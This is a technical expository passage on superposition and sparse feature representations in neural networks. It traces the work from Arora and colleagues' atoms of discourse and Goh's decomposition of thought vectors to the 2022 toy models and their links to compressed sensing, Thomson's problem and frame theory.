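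Their explanation starts from a model of how text arises, which the same five authors had developed in an earlier paper. Each point in a text has a topic, or "discourse", represented by a vector c of length 1. The probability that the next word is w is proportional to exp(c·v), where v is the vector of w. The topic vector drifts slowly over the unit sphere, so neighbouring words come from nearly the same topic. When fitted to Wikipedia, the model concentrates each topic's probability on roughly a hundred words.

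The inner product of two word vectors trained on this model approximates the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of the two words. PMI is the logarithm of how many times more often the words occur near each other than they would by chance.

Suppose we take two unrelated words, w₁ and w₂, where w₁ is r times as frequent as w₂, and replace every occurrence of either with a new word w. What vector should w have?

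1. Assume that no other word occurs near both w₁ and w₂. A word that used to occur near w₁ now occurs near w equally often.
2. The new word is more frequent than w₁ by a factor of 1 + 1/r. The PMI of w with the neighbours of w₁ is therefore lower than that of w₁ by log(1 + 1/r).
3. By the same reasoning, the PMI with the neighbours of w₂ falls by log(1 + r).
4. The new vector must therefore have nearly the same inner products with the neighbours of w₁ as v₁ had, and nearly the same inner products with the neighbours of w₂ as v₂ had. The sum v₁ + v₂ roughly achieves this, and the two reductions in PMI shrink its terms.

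The result is

v ≈ (1 − c₁ log(1 + 1/r))v₁ + (1 − c₂ log(1 + r))v₂,

where c₁ and c₂ are small positive constants. The derivation also assumes that the original vectors fit the PMI values perfectly, and that the vectors of a word's neighbours scatter evenly around that word's own direction.

Arora and colleagues carried out this replacement on real text. They used 300-dimensional vectors trained on about 3 billion words of Wikipedia, merged random pairs of words, and trained a vector for each merged word while leaving all other vectors fixed. The cosine of the angle between the new vector and the plane containing the original words' vectors, v₁ and v₂, averaged 0.97, compared with about 0.08 for a random vector.

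The weight on the more frequent word was close to 1, and the weight on the rarer word was about 1 − 0.5 log₁₀ r, where r is the frequency of the more common word divided by that of the rarer one. When r is 10, the rarer word supplies only one in eleven occurrences of the merged word but still has a weight of about 0.5. Rare senses remain large enough to detect because the weight falls only with the logarithm of r. The fit was loose, though. The correlation between the weight and −log r was 0.67, so the frequency ratio explains a bit less than half of the variation.

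The paper presents the result of the merging experiment as a surprise and derives the formula afterwards. The derivation explains why the weight falls logarithmically, but the paper did not calculate the constants in advance, so it did not predict the 0.5. Extending the result from merged words to real ones is an extrapolation, because Arora and colleagues treated the separate vectors for the senses of "tie" as hypothetical and did not compare the word's vector with them.

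### Atoms of discourse

Knowing that the vector for "tie" is a sum doesn't tell us what the parts are, because any vector is a sum of others in infinitely many ways. Arora and colleagues narrowed the choice by requiring words to share their parts. If a clothing topic contributes to "tie", it should also contribute to "jacket" and "shoe". They therefore looked for n directions A₁, …, Aₙ of length 1 such that every word vector v satisfies

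v = a₁A₁ + a₂A₂ + … + aₙAₙ + a small error,

with at most k of the coefficients nonzero. They called the directions atoms of discourse. To find them they used k-SVD, an algorithm that alternates between choosing the coefficients for the current directions and improving the directions for the current coefficients. The input was about 60,000 word vectors, and the best results came with k = 5 and n of about 2,000. That is almost seven atoms for each of the 300 dimensions.

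An atom has no name, but the words whose vectors lie closest to it show what it is about. These are the five atoms for "tie":

| Some of the nearest words | Apparent topic |
|---|---|
| trousers, blouse, waistcoat | Clothing |
| season, teams, league | Sports competitions |
| scoreline, goalless, equaliser | Drawn football matches |
| wires, cables, wiring | Electrical wiring |
| operatic, soprano, mezzo | Opera singing |

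The clothing and football atoms match recognisable senses of the word, but the opera atom does not. Arora and colleagues say that the last atom or two are often mistakes. They had listed the physical act of fastening as one of the word's meanings, but no atom clearly matches it, though the wiring atom may partly reflect it. Their algorithm allowed negative coefficients but produced almost none, and the atoms it chose for a single word usually had small inner products with one another.

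A test modelled on a police line-up measured how well atoms match senses in general. It used 200 ambiguous words with a total of 704 senses, taken from the dictionary database WordNet. College students described each sense with eight related words. For each word, the algorithm received a line-up of 20 senses, made up of all the word's true senses and a random selection from other words. When it picked four senses, 63% of its picks were correct and it found 70% of the true senses. Random picks would score about 18% and 20%. Graduate students who weren't native speakers of English did about as well as the algorithm.

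Three existing methods that cluster a word's neighbours scored little better than chance, but they were designed to group web search results, so the comparison is somewhat unfair. Applying the same sparse coding to other word vectors is more informative. With GloVe, a widely used alternative, both scores fell by less than one percentage point, and with word2vec they fell by 2.3 and 4.9 points. The sparse structure is therefore not specific to vectors trained on the random-topic model.

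Arora and colleagues ran sparse coding a second time, on the atoms themselves, and got the best results when each atom combined two of 200 broader directions. The atom for biochemistry was roughly the sum of a direction for biology and one for chemistry. Related atoms overlap more than unrelated ones, so they aren't scattered like the random directions in Vompa's theorem.

A word vector also differs from the activation vector of a network processing a sentence. The vector for "tie" summarises every occurrence of the word in Wikipedia. Its five atoms describe topics that mostly appear in different sentences, whereas the k active features in the recovery theorems are all present in one input. Arora and colleagues had shown that a trained vector can contain a sparse sum, but not that a network keeps several features separate while processing a single input.

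A dictionary's readability is weak evidence that training produced those particular directions. Templeton (2020), in *Inherently Interpretable Sparse Word Embeddings through Sparse Coding*, built a dictionary from existing word vectors, so each entry of the sparse code stands for a word or a syntactic concept. Models trained on these codes performed well, even though a person had chosen what the dictionary could contain.

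### Atoms in deeper networks

Gabriel Goh applied the idea to deep networks in his 2016 essay *Decoding The Thought Vector*. Many networks of the time consisted of an encoder, which compresses an input into a short vector, and a decoder, which turns that vector into an output. Others had already found meaningful directions in such vectors. For instance, adding the average vector of several smiling faces to the vector of another face can make the decoder draw a smile. Goh conjectured that each vector is a sum of a few such directions. He argued from sparse recovery that the directions could outnumber the vector's entries if few are active at once and they differ enough from one another.

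He then ran k-SVD on the vectors of two trained networks. The first was an autoencoder for photographs of faces. Its atoms corresponded to the angle of the head, the lighting, facial hair, sunglasses and expressions, and adding an atom to the vector of an existing picture changed the picture the decoder produced. This is better evidence than a list of similar images because it shows that the decoder responds to the direction. The second was NeuralTalk2, which generates captions for images. For an image of a keyboard and some Lego figures, its caption mentioned only computer equipment. Goh's decomposition contained an atom for keyboards and another for skateboarders, which was apparently how the network had represented the figures, so the vector encoded them even though the caption didn't mention them.

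Goh judged the atoms by looking at examples, and he could not explain why one that seemed to count up to four also turned "airplanes" into "knives". He presented sparse structure in deep networks as a hypothesis to try out. He closed by asking whether the structure came from the data or from the design of the network, and whether the vectors were exactly sparse sums or only approximately so. He also wondered how the decoder reads the atoms, and mentioned a suggestion that it might carry out one step of a sparse coding algorithm.

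### Cars stored among dog detectors

Another group of researchers, including Goh, reached superposition by studying individual neurons. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) examined InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs, and found a neuron that responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Neurons like this make it much harder to trace how a network works. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another neuron with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections between meanings.

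Olah and colleagues found a possible reason for such neurons in one part of the network. A neuron in a middle layer detects cars by responding to windows above wheels. The next layer has no neuron devoted to cars, and the weights spread the car signal over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. They called this superposition. They argued that it saves neurons for more important tasks, and that later layers can still distinguish cars from dogs as long as the two don't appear together. Similarly, when two features share one dimension, the readout fails only if both are active.

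The car neuron shows that the network had already separated cars from dogs, so it did not mix them merely because it couldn't tell them apart. This does not establish that the layer has more features than dimensions. Rotating the feature directions could also spread cars over several neurons, and Olah and colleagues did not count the features in the layer. Their mathematical support was a remark that high-dimensional spaces have room for exponentially many almost orthogonal vectors. As the hundred-and-one features showed, this does not guarantee that a network can tell them apart.

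### Where the numbers came from

Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, describe SAEs as coming from a theoretical hypothesis that researchers confirmed in a toy setting and then scaled up. This fits the SAE itself, but researchers had been extracting dictionaries from trained vectors since at least 2016, and they worked in a different order. Arora and colleagues were inspired by the known fact that word analogies work as vector arithmetic. They assumed that a sparse sum lay behind each word vector, and the assumption passed tests that it could have failed. Goh made the same assumption about deep networks before examining them, which comes closer to a prediction, although "meaningful atoms" is a loose standard for success. The recovery theorems made both attempts reasonable, but gave no reason to expect training to produce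 a sparse code.

None of these researchers used the theorems to calculate how many features a trained network should have. Arora and colleagues arrived at about 2,000 atoms by running k-SVD several times from different random starting points. The runs found many of the same atoms, and combining two dictionaries and merging the duplicates left about the same number. Goh was surprised that such a small dictionary was enough for the captioning network. *Learning and Evaluating Sparse Interpretable Sentence Embeddings* (2018) followed both precedents with sentence vectors and again used 2,000 atoms.

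The number of atoms could not have been calculated from the theorems, because it depends heavily on a constant they leave unspecified. Suppose recovery needs m = Ck log(n/k) dimensions, where n is the number of atoms and C is the constant. For the word vectors, m = 300 and k = 5, so n is about 6 × 10²⁶ if C is 1 and about 2,000 if C is 10. The second figure matches the number that Arora and colleagues found, but only because of the choice of C.

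## The 2022 toy model: when networks store more features than dimensions

Elhage and colleagues trained a small network on synthetic data whose true features they knew, so they could read from its weights how many features it stored and in which directions. Researchers who extracted atoms from word vectors and image networks had no list of true features to compare the atoms with.

### The experiment

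The network has to copy its input through a layer that is too narrow for it:

1. Generate an input x with n entries, one for each feature. Each entry is nonzero with probability p, independently of the others, and a nonzero entry is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1.
2. Compress the input to m numbers, h = Wx, where m is smaller than n.
3. Rebuild the input as x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b). This reads h along each feature's own direction wᵢ, adds a constant bᵢ, called the bias, and applies the ReLU.
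4. Compute the loss, Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)², and adjust W and b by gradient descent to reduce its average over many inputs.

The number Iᵢ is the importance of feature i, included because some features help with a task more than others. A network that has to distinguish dog breeds, for instance, benefits greatly from detecting floppy ears. The researchers chose the uniform distribution arbitrarily, and say an exponential or power-law distribution would have been just as natural.

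Using Wᵀ for the readout, instead of training a separate matrix, makes it clear which direction represents each feature. The bias can supply a feature's average value as a constant guess when the network drops that feature. When the network stores the feature, a negative bias can cancel small positive interference.

The control is a linear model, x′ = WᵀWx + b, which is the same network without the ReLU.

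### What the networks stored

Two measurements describe how the network represents each feature. The length of wᵢ is close to 1 if the network stores feature i and close to 0 if it doesn't. The total squared overlap of the other features with the direction of wᵢ is zero if feature i has a dimension to itself. If the total is 1 or more, some combination of other features can activate that direction as strongly as feature i can.

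The smallest demonstration has five features of decreasing importance and two dimensions. When every feature is always active, the ReLU network gives the two most important features a dimension each and drops the rest. When each feature is active with probability p = 0.2, the network stores four features as two antipodal pairs, and at p = 0.1 it stores all five.

The main runs had n = 20 and m = 5, with each feature 0.7 times as important as the one before, so the first five features account for about 83% of the total importance. The linear model stored exactly these five, in orthogonal directions, regardless of p. The ReLU model did the same when every feature was always active. Elhage and colleagues found that it stored more features as p fell. At first, the less important features formed antipodal pairs while the most important ones kept their own dimensions. At the lowest values of p,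 every stored feature shared its dimensions with others, and negative biases limited positive interference.

A larger version, with n = 80, m = 20 and each feature 0.9 times as important as the one before, showed essentially the same pattern. Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI independently reproduced the basic results.

### Feature benefit against interference

The behaviour of the linear model was predictable. Elhage and colleagues adapted an earlier analysis of linear networks by Andrew Saxe and colleagues, which gives a loss of the form

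Σ Iᵢ(1 − ‖wᵢ‖²)² + Σ Iⱼ(wᵢ·wⱼ)²,

where the second sum runs over all pairs with i ≠ j. The first sum, the feature benefit, falls as the network stores more features at full length. The second is interference, which rises as their directions overlap.

Together, the two sums measure how far WᵀW is from the identity matrix, with each row weighted by importance. Since WᵀW has rank at most m, this weighted distance is at least the sum of the n − m smallest importances, by a classical theorem on low-rank approximation. Storing the m most important features orthogonally and dropping the others reaches that minimum, so no arrangement with overlapping directions can do better.

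If the features are equally important, some arrangements that use superposition do as well as those that don't. Take three directions 120 degrees apart in a plane, each with squared length 2/3. The first sum is 3 × (1/3)² = 1/3, and the second is 6 × (1/3)² = 2/3. The total is 1, the same as storing two features perfectly and dropping the third. A linear network can therefore do as well with superposition as without it, but never better.

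This conclusion depends on the loss including errors on every output. If it included only errors on active features, and only one feature were active at a time, interference on the other outputs would not increase the loss. Even a linear network could then store any number of features with zero loss.

With the ReLU, the loss no longer has such a simple form, but we can split it according to how many features are active:

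L = (1 − p)ⁿL₀ + p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹L₁ + … + pⁿLₙ.

Here Lₖ collects the losses from all inputs with exactly k active features. L₀ only penalises positive biases, because the correct output is zero for every feature. L₁ includes the simplest case of interference, in which a single active feature affects the readings of inactive ones. When the active feature has value 1, its contribution is

Σ Iᵢ(1 − ReLU(‖wᵢ‖² + bᵢ))² + Σ Iⱼ ReLU(wᵢ·wⱼ + bⱼ)².

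These are the same two forces as in the linear model, except that the ReLU keeps negative interference from adding to the loss. An antipodal pair of unit-length features, each with importance 1, adds 2 to the second sum of the linear loss but nothing to L₁.

Positive interference still causes errors, which a bias can reduce but not remove. Suppose five directions are spread evenly around a plane, so that neighbours are 72 degrees apart. If each direction has length 1, a feature at full strength adds 0.31 to each neighbour's reading. A squared length of 1.45 for every direction and a bias of −0.45 on every output would cancel this interference, and a feature at full strength would still read as 1. But a feature at half strength would then read as about 0.28 instead of 0.5. Training has to balance the two errors, and the trained networks had slightly negative biases and slightly longer directions.

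L₁ matters most when features are rare. With n = 20 and p = 0.01, about 82% of inputs have no active feature, 16.5% have one, and 1.7% have more. So about 91% of inputs with any active features have exactly one, and antipodal storage makes no error on those inputs.

This argument needs np, the average number of active features, to be small, and a small p does not guarantee that. If 20 features are active on average out of a very large number, only about one input in 24 million has exactly one active feature. The argument can still work in a wide network if each feature overlaps with only a few others. Interference with a feature in an antipodal pair depends only on whether its partner is also active, which has probability p however many other features there are. Elhage and colleagues found that their networks often arranged features so that each interfered with only a few others.

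The linear result followed from existing theory. But the paper describes the ReLU network's superposition as a surprising observation and then explains it by splitting up the loss, a calculation anyone could have done beforehand.

### A phase diagram for two features

Elhage and colleagues returned to the smallest case, two features in one dimension, to separate the effects of rarity and importance. They fixed the importance of the first feature at 1, varied the importance I of the second from 0.1 to 10, and varied p from 1 to 0.01. For each combination they trained ten networks, discarded the one with the highest loss, and averaged the rest. The resulting map has three regions, and they compare it to a phase diagram in physics. In one region the network drops the second feature, in another it stores that feature in superposition, and in the third it gives that feature the whole dimension.

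They also compared the losses of three fixed solutions. We can derive these losses for features with uniformly distributed values, if a dropped feature is read as its average:

| Weights | Result | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| [1, 0] | Second feature dropped | I(p/3 − p²/4) |
| [0, 1] | First feature dropped | p/3 − p²/4 |
| [1, −1] | Both features stored | (1 + I)p²/6 |

The expression p/3 − p²/4 is the variance of one feature. The antipodal solution again fails only when both features are active. Each reading is then too low by the smaller of the two values, and the square of that error averages 1/6.

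As in the earlier example, sharing is better once p is small enough, whatever the features' importances. When the second feature is no more important than the first, the crossover is at p = 4I/(2 + 5I). This is about 0.57 when the features are equally important and 0.16 when one is ten times as important as the other. With values of only 0 and 1, the same comparison gave a crossover of 1/3. Sharing does better here because two active features usually have different values, so they don't cancel completely.

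At a crossover, the lowest available loss is continuous but its slope changes abruptly, and the best weights jump from one solution to another. Physicists call this a first-order phase change. The trained networks showed similar boundaries, as did networks with three features and two dimensions. The calculation for three features compared dropping one feature with two ways of forming an antipodal pair. It left out spreading all three features around the plane, so it could not show where that arrangement would give the lowest loss.

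In a comment that Elhage and colleagues published with their paper, Tom McGrath of DeepMind calculated the exact expected loss for every pair of weights, instead of three chosen pairs. He left out the bias, split each feature's distribution into a spike at zero and a continuous part, and integrated only over the region where the ReLU's input is positive.

McGrath found an additional solution in which both weights are close to +1/√2. It occurs when features are common and both are important. The layer then stores roughly the sum of the two features, and the readout gives both the same value, so he called this the "confused feature" regime. The researchers had seen correlated features merge in this way, but had not realised that independent ones could too.

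The missing bias seems to explain this regime, at least for equally important features. The confused solution has a loss of p/3 − p²/4. Without a bias, dropping one feature gives a loss of p/3, because the network has to output zero for it, and antipodal storage gives a loss of p²/3. The confused solution is the best of the three when p is above 4/7. With a bias, dropping one feature also gives a loss of p/3 − p²/4, so the confused solution is no longer better. When features are common, their average values are large, and a network without a bias has to use its single dimension to represent those averages.

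In McGrath's calculation, the map's boundaries are also less sharp than in the comparison of three solutions. Some of the best weights change smoothly with p, which explains a blurry area where the three regions meet. For other settings, the loss has two minima, and gradient descent may miss the better one because it can be reached from far fewer starting points than the worse one. A region of the map can therefore reflect the difficulty of training as well as which solution is best.

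### The fourth-moment condition

How rare do features have to be before sharing pays? Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, answered this exactly for a related network. Its task is to compute a single number from the features,

y = v₁x₁² + v₂x₂² + … + vₙxₙ²,

where vᵢ is the importance of feature i. The network has only m dimensions, and its output is ‖Wx‖² + b. The features are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. Let κ be their fourth moment, the average of xᵢ⁴. For variables with this mean and variance, κ equals the kurtosis, which measures how much of the variance comes from rare, large values.

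Expanding ‖Wx‖² gives two kinds of error. If the squared length of wᵢ differs from vᵢ, the error is proportional to xᵢ², which has variance κ − 1. If two directions overlap, the output contains an unwanted multiple of xᵢxⱼ, which has variance 1. These errors are uncorrelated, and the best bias cancels their average, so the expected loss is

(κ − 1) Σ (‖wᵢ‖² − vᵢ)² + 2 Σ (wᵢ·wⱼ)²,

with the second sum again over all i ≠ j.

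At κ = 3, the value for a normal distribution, both sums have a weight of 2. The problem is then the same kind of low-rank approximation as in the linear model, and sharing doesn't lower the loss. If κ is above 3, the loss gives more weight to failing to represent a feature than to interference, so sharing can lower it. If κ is below 3, the loss is lowest when the network stores the m most important features and drops the rest.

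Two equally important features in one dimension illustrate the threshold. With v₁ = v₂ = 1, dropping one feature gives a loss of κ − 1. Storing both in opposite directions, at the best length, gives a loss of 4(κ − 1)/(κ + 1), which is lower exactly when κ is above 3.

κ rises as a feature becomes rarer. If a feature is nonzero with probability p and its nonzero values are uniform on an interval centred on zero, then κ = 9/(5p), so κ exceeds 3 and sharing a dimension becomes worthwhile below p = 0.6. At p = 0.05, κ is 36, and the antipodal pair has a loss of about 3.8, compared with 35 for dropping one feature. If the nonzero values are instead all +a or −a for some fixed a, κ is 1/p and the threshold is p = 1/3. Sharing doesn't strictly require sparsity in this model, because a feature that is almost never exactly zero can also have κ above 3 if it occasionally takes large values. The Laplace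 distribution, for example, has a kurtosis of 6.

Scherlis and colleagues then worked out how the network should divide its dimensions among features of different importance. They measured a feature's share of a dimension, which they call its capacity, by

Cᵢ = ‖wᵢ‖⁴ / Σⱼ (wᵢ·wⱼ)²,

where the sum includes j = i. Capacity is 1 for a feature orthogonal to all others and 1/2 for each member of an antipodal pair with equal lengths. The capacities can't add up to more than m.

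When κ is above 3, each increase in a feature's capacity reduces the loss by less than the one before. The best allocation therefore spreads capacity so that a small increase would reduce the loss equally for every partly stored feature. Features with importance above a threshold λ get a full dimension, those below 2λ/(κ − 1) get none, and those in between share dimensions. The upper limit of this sharing range is (κ − 1)/2 times the lower one, so the range vanishes at κ = 3 and spans a factor of 17.5 at κ = 36. When κ is below 3, each increase reduces the loss by more than the one before, so every feature gets either a full dimension or none.

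The networks they trained with six features and three dimensions matched the calculated map. They saw the same general pattern when they replaced squaring with ReLU or GeLU, a smoother version of ReLU. The exact calculation did not cover either function.

Shi and colleagues also trained versions of the original toy network, which differed in some respects from the quadratic model. With six features and three dimensions, a feature at least 2.5 times as important as the other five always gets its own dimension in the quadratic model. In the original ReLU network, a feature could share a dimension even when it was orders of magnitude more important than the rest. That feature's capacity also stayed close to 1/2 over a large part of the map, presumably because of antipodal pairs, whereas capacity in the quadratic model changed smoothly. Shi and colleagues therefore limit the fourth-moment result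 to the quadratic loss and warn against applying it to other models without checking its assumptions.

### What compressed sensing adds

Neither of these calculations gives a general limit on how many features a ReLU network can store. For that, Elhage and colleagues turn to compressed sensing in an appendix, where they consider a slightly more general network, ReLU(W₂W₁x − b), whose readout matrix W₂ may differ from the transpose of W₁. According to their Theorem 1, m must be at least of order k log(n/k) if W₁ has the restricted isometry property for vectors with k nonzero entries and the network's output is always within a small distance ε of its input.

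The proof turns the network into a sparse-recovery algorithm:

1. Apply the network's readout to W₁x, which gives an estimate within ε of x.
2. Keep the k largest entries of the estimate. If ε is small enough, these are the active features.
3. Among the vectors in which only those features are active, find the one closest to the estimate that W₁ maps to the given h. The restricted isometry property ensures that only x itself fits.

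The lower bound that Do Ba and colleagues had proved for sparse recovery then applies to W₁.

For fixed k, the bound allows n to grow exponentially with m. With k = 20 and the constant set to 1, 768 dimensions could hold about 10¹⁸ features. But the toy data have a fixed p, not a fixed k. Adding features to the list also adds active features to each input, about pn of them on average. Substituting k = pn gives

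m ≥ pn ln(1/p), or n/m ≤ 1/(p ln(1/p)).

The number of features is now at most proportional to the number of dimensions. The ceiling is 6.7 features per dimension at p = 0.05, 22 at p = 0.01 and 145 at p = 0.001. In 768 dimensions, p = 0.001 allows about 111,000 features, of which 111 are active on a typical input. These figures show how the ceiling changes with p, but they are not exact because they leave out a constant in the proof, which is less than 1 and would raise them. The formula is meant for rare features and gives a uselessly high ceiling when p is close to 1.

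In information theory, ln(1/p) is the information gained by learning that a particular feature is active. Multiplying it by pn gives roughly the information needed to specify which features are active, so the width has to grow in proportion to that information.

The experiments agreed with the proportionality. In networks with many more features than dimensions, doubling m doubled the number of features learned. Growth at least this fast is easy to achieve, because two copies of a network side by side store twice as many features in twice as many dimensions. If the theorem's assumptions hold, growth can't be much faster.

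Those assumptions exclude many of the networks that training produced. If a network drops a feature, its column of W₁ is zero, and the restricted isometry property fails even for k = 1. Counting only the features the network keeps fixes this, but any antipodal pair still breaks the property at k = 2, because the two features can cancel. The network works well on average because these features are rarely active together, but the theorem requires accurate recovery of every sparse input.

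Another problem with the accuracy assumption is that the second step of the proof can fail to distinguish a weakly active feature from an inactive one unless ε is less than about half the smallest active value. In the toy data, active values can be arbitrarily close to zero, so no single ε is small enough for every input.

The theorem may not need the accuracy assumption. If the restricted isometry property holds with a small enough constant, basis pursuit can stably recover sparse vectors from W₁x, so the lower bound applies however inaccurate the ReLU readout is. The bound is therefore a limit on the matrix, and a network that had to recover every sparse input might store fewer features than the bound allows, because the ReLU readout is much weaker than basis pursuit.

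Elhage and colleagues interpret the bound as an upper limit on superposition, and it gives no reason to expect superposition to occur. For example, the linear model at p = 0.001 satisfies the bound but stores only one feature per dimension.

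## Polytopes in the toy model, and polytopes in compressed sensing

Elhage and colleagues also trained toy networks with n = 400 features and m = 30 dimensions. They made all the features equally important and equally rare, so that only p could affect how many features a network stored. The learned feature directions pointed to the corners of regular shapes, such as triangles, pentagons and tetrahedra. Shapes like these, in any number of dimensions, are called polytopes. Polytopes also appear in the theory of compressed sensing, where David Donoho and Jared Tanner used them to work out exactly when basis pursuit succeeds.

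### Plateaus at one dimension and at half a dimension

Because stored features have a length of about 1 and dropped ones about 0, the sum of the squared lengths is roughly the number of stored features. Elhage and colleagues divided m by this sum to get the average number of dimensions per stored feature, and plotted it against sparsity. As the features became rarer and the network stored more of them, the curve stayed close to 1 over one range of sparsity and close to 1/2 over another, rather than falling smoothly. At 1/2, the 30 dimensions held about 60 features, arranged in antipodal pairs. Kshitij Sachan of Redwood Research independently reproduced the plot.

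An average can hide differences between features, so they also defined a dimensionality for each one:

Dᵢ = ‖wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (ŵᵢ·wⱼ)²,

where ŵᵢ is wᵢ rescaled to length 1 and the sum includes j = i. The numerator measures how strongly the network stores feature i, and the denominator measures how much all the features together overlap with its direction. Multiplying both by ‖wᵢ‖² gives the capacity that Scherlis and colleagues defined, so the two papers use one quantity under two names.

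In a regular pentagon with directions of length 1, each feature has two neighbours at 72 degrees and two more features at 144 degrees. The inner products are 0.31 and −0.81, and their squares are 0.095 and 0.655. The denominator is 1 + 2(0.095 + 0.655) = 2.5, so the dimensionality is 2/5. The same calculation gives the other values that Elhage and colleagues found:

| Shape | Features | Dimensions | Squared overlaps with the others | Dimensionality | Positive overlaps |
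|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 1/3 | 3/4 | none |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 1/2 | 2/3 | none |
| Antipodal pair | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | none |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 3/2 | 2/5 | two of 0.31 |
| Square antiprism | 8 | 3 | 5/3 | 3/8 | two of 0.33, two of 0.14 |

In a plot of every feature of every network, the points gathered along lines at these fractions and at 0, the value for a dropped feature. There was no separate line at 1. When features are common and equally important, a network loses nothing by storing mixtures of them, so individual features don't have their own dimensions even though the average is 1.

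Each fraction is the number of dimensions in the shape divided by the number of features. This holds for any tight frame whose directions all have the same length, because the squared overlaps with any one direction add up to n/m. Different shapes can therefore have the same dimensionality. The corners of a cube also have a dimensionality of 3/8, and twisting the top face of the cube by 45 degrees turns it into the square antiprism in the table. The twist reduces the sum of each feature's squared positive overlaps from 0.33 to 0.26, so a ReLU readout has less interference with the antiprism.

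### Why the shares add up to at most m

Elhage and colleagues noticed that the dimensionalities added up to about m when the network packed its features efficiently. In a comment published with the paper, Fred Zhang explained why, using the leverage score, a standard quantity in numerical linear algebra. For any direction u, feature i contributes some share of the total Σⱼ(wⱼ·u)², and its leverage score is the largest share it contributes for any choice of u. Choosing u = ŵᵢ gives a share of Dᵢ, so a feature's dimensionality can't be larger than its leverage score. The leverage scores add up to the rank of W, which is at most m, so the dimensionalities also add up to at most m. Zhang pointed out that dimensionality and leverage score are equal when the feature directions are spread evenly over the space.

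The same limit follows from the earlier result on linear readouts, so it could have been derived before the experiment. Scherlis and colleagues note that if the features are independent and have equal variance, Dᵢ is the squared correlation between xᵢ and its reading wᵢ·h. This is the R² that a linear readout along the feature's own direction can achieve after rescaling. The average R² of linear readouts is at most m/n, so the Dᵢ of all n features sum to at most m.

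Scherlis and colleagues also worked out which arrangements reach the limit. The features must split into blocks that occupy orthogonal subspaces, and the directions within each block must form a tight frame, possibly with unequal lengths. Within a block, a feature's dimensionality is proportional to its squared length. The polytopes of the toy model are small blocks of this kind. But a single block containing every feature also reaches the limit, and it can divide the m dimensions among the features in any proportions, as long as no feature gets more than one dimension. The limit therefore can't explain why training produced small blocks in which feature dimensionality took only a few particular fractional values.

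### Points that repel each other on a sphere

In 1904 the physicist J. J. Thomson asked how a given number of electrons would settle on the surface of a sphere if they repelled one another. Two electrons sit at opposite poles, three form a triangle around the equator, and four form a tetrahedron. Eight form a square antiprism. This otherwise rather obscure shape also appears in the toy model, which is one reason Elhage and colleagues compare the model to Thomson's problem.

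The comparison also has a basis in the loss. Recall that when features are rare, most of the loss that depends on the arrangement comes from inputs with one active feature. Suppose the network stores a fixed number of features at length 1, drops the rest and has no bias. The only part of this loss that still depends on the directions is the interference, which for a feature at full strength is

Σ ReLU(wᵢ·wⱼ)², summed over all i ≠ j.

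Minimising it means arranging mutually repelling points on a sphere, as in Thomson's problem, except that two points stop repelling each other once they are 90 degrees apart.

How many features can a network store before this sum has to be positive? The mathematician Robert Rankin answered an equivalent question in 1955. The limit is 2m, and the proof is short:

1. Take a set of directions with no positive overlaps, and pick one of them, w. Subtract from every other direction its component along w.
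2. For any two of the others, u and v, this changes their inner product from u·v to u·v − (u·w)(v·w). Both u·w and v·w are zero or negative, so their product is zero or positive, and the new inner product is still not positive.
3. At most one direction vanishes in the subtraction, the exact opposite of w. The rest now lie in m − 1 dimensions and still have no positive overlaps.
4. Each dimension therefore accounts for at most two directions, which gives 2m in total.

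A set can reach 2m directions only if it contains the opposite of each one. Each opposite pair must then be perpendicular to all the other directions, because a direction that overlaps negatively with w overlaps positively with −w. The only arrangement of 2m features without positive interference is thus m orthogonal antipodal pairs. For m = 30, that gives 60 features at half a dimension each, which matches the plateau. Adding a 61st feature would cause positive interference between some features even when only one is active. This explains why the curve should stay at 1/2 over some range of sparsity, but not how wide that range should be.

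Smaller sets without positive overlaps also split into orthogonal blocks, and a block of d dimensions holds at most d + 1 features. The symmetrical blocks are the antipodal pair, the triangle, the tetrahedron and their higher-dimensional counterparts. They include all the shapes in the table with a dimensionality of 1/2 or more. If every block holds d + 1 features, the number of stored features is m plus the number of blocks, so one-dimensional blocks store the most features.

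Geometers call a shape made from two polytopes in orthogonal subspaces a tegum product. For example, Thomson's solution for five electrons is a triangular bipyramid, with three points around the equator and one at each pole, so it is the tegum product of a triangle and an antipodal pair. If all five points shared the three dimensions equally, each would have a dimensionality of 3/5. Elhage and colleagues saw no line at 3/5. They found features at 2/3 and 1/2 occurring together, as expected if the triangle's three features share two dimensions and the pair shares one. Features in orthogonal subspaces don't interfere with each other. Elhage and colleagues suggest that this suits the toy model, since interference from many features at once could greatly increase the loss. The split into orthogonal subspaces could also explain why shapes from a three-dimensional problem appear in a layer with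 30 dimensions.

### What frame theory could have suggested

Mathematicians already had a theory of evenly spread directions. In 2003 John Benedetto and Matthew Fickus studied the frame potential, the sum of (wᵢ·wⱼ)² over all pairs, including i = j. Shi and colleagues cite their work for the lower bound on total overlap derived earlier. With the i = j terms included, the bound is n²/m, and only tight frames reach it. Benedetto and Fickus also proved that every local minimum of the frame potential is a tight frame, so gradually reducing it can't leave the directions stuck near a worse arrangement. The corners of every regular polygon and every Platonic solid form a tight frame.

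Someone who knew this theory in 2022 had good reason to expect regular shapes. With the vector lengths fixed, the frame potential equals the interference term in the linear toy model's loss plus a constant. However, the frame potential penalizes negative overlaps as much as positive ones, and the ReLU network's loss doesn't. Reversing one of the three directions in a triangle leaves the frame potential unchanged but changes two of the overlaps from −1/2 to 1/2.

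For five features in three dimensions, all with directions of length 1, the lowest possible frame potential is 25/3, or about 8.33. Any arrangement that reaches it gives each feature a dimensionality of 3/5. A triangle and an antipodal pair have a higher frame potential, 8.5. Minimising the frame potential would therefore produce the line at 3/5 that was missing from the experiment. The triangle and pair, which did appear, have no positive overlaps, and Rankin's argument shows that no tight frame of five equal-length directions in three dimensions has this property.

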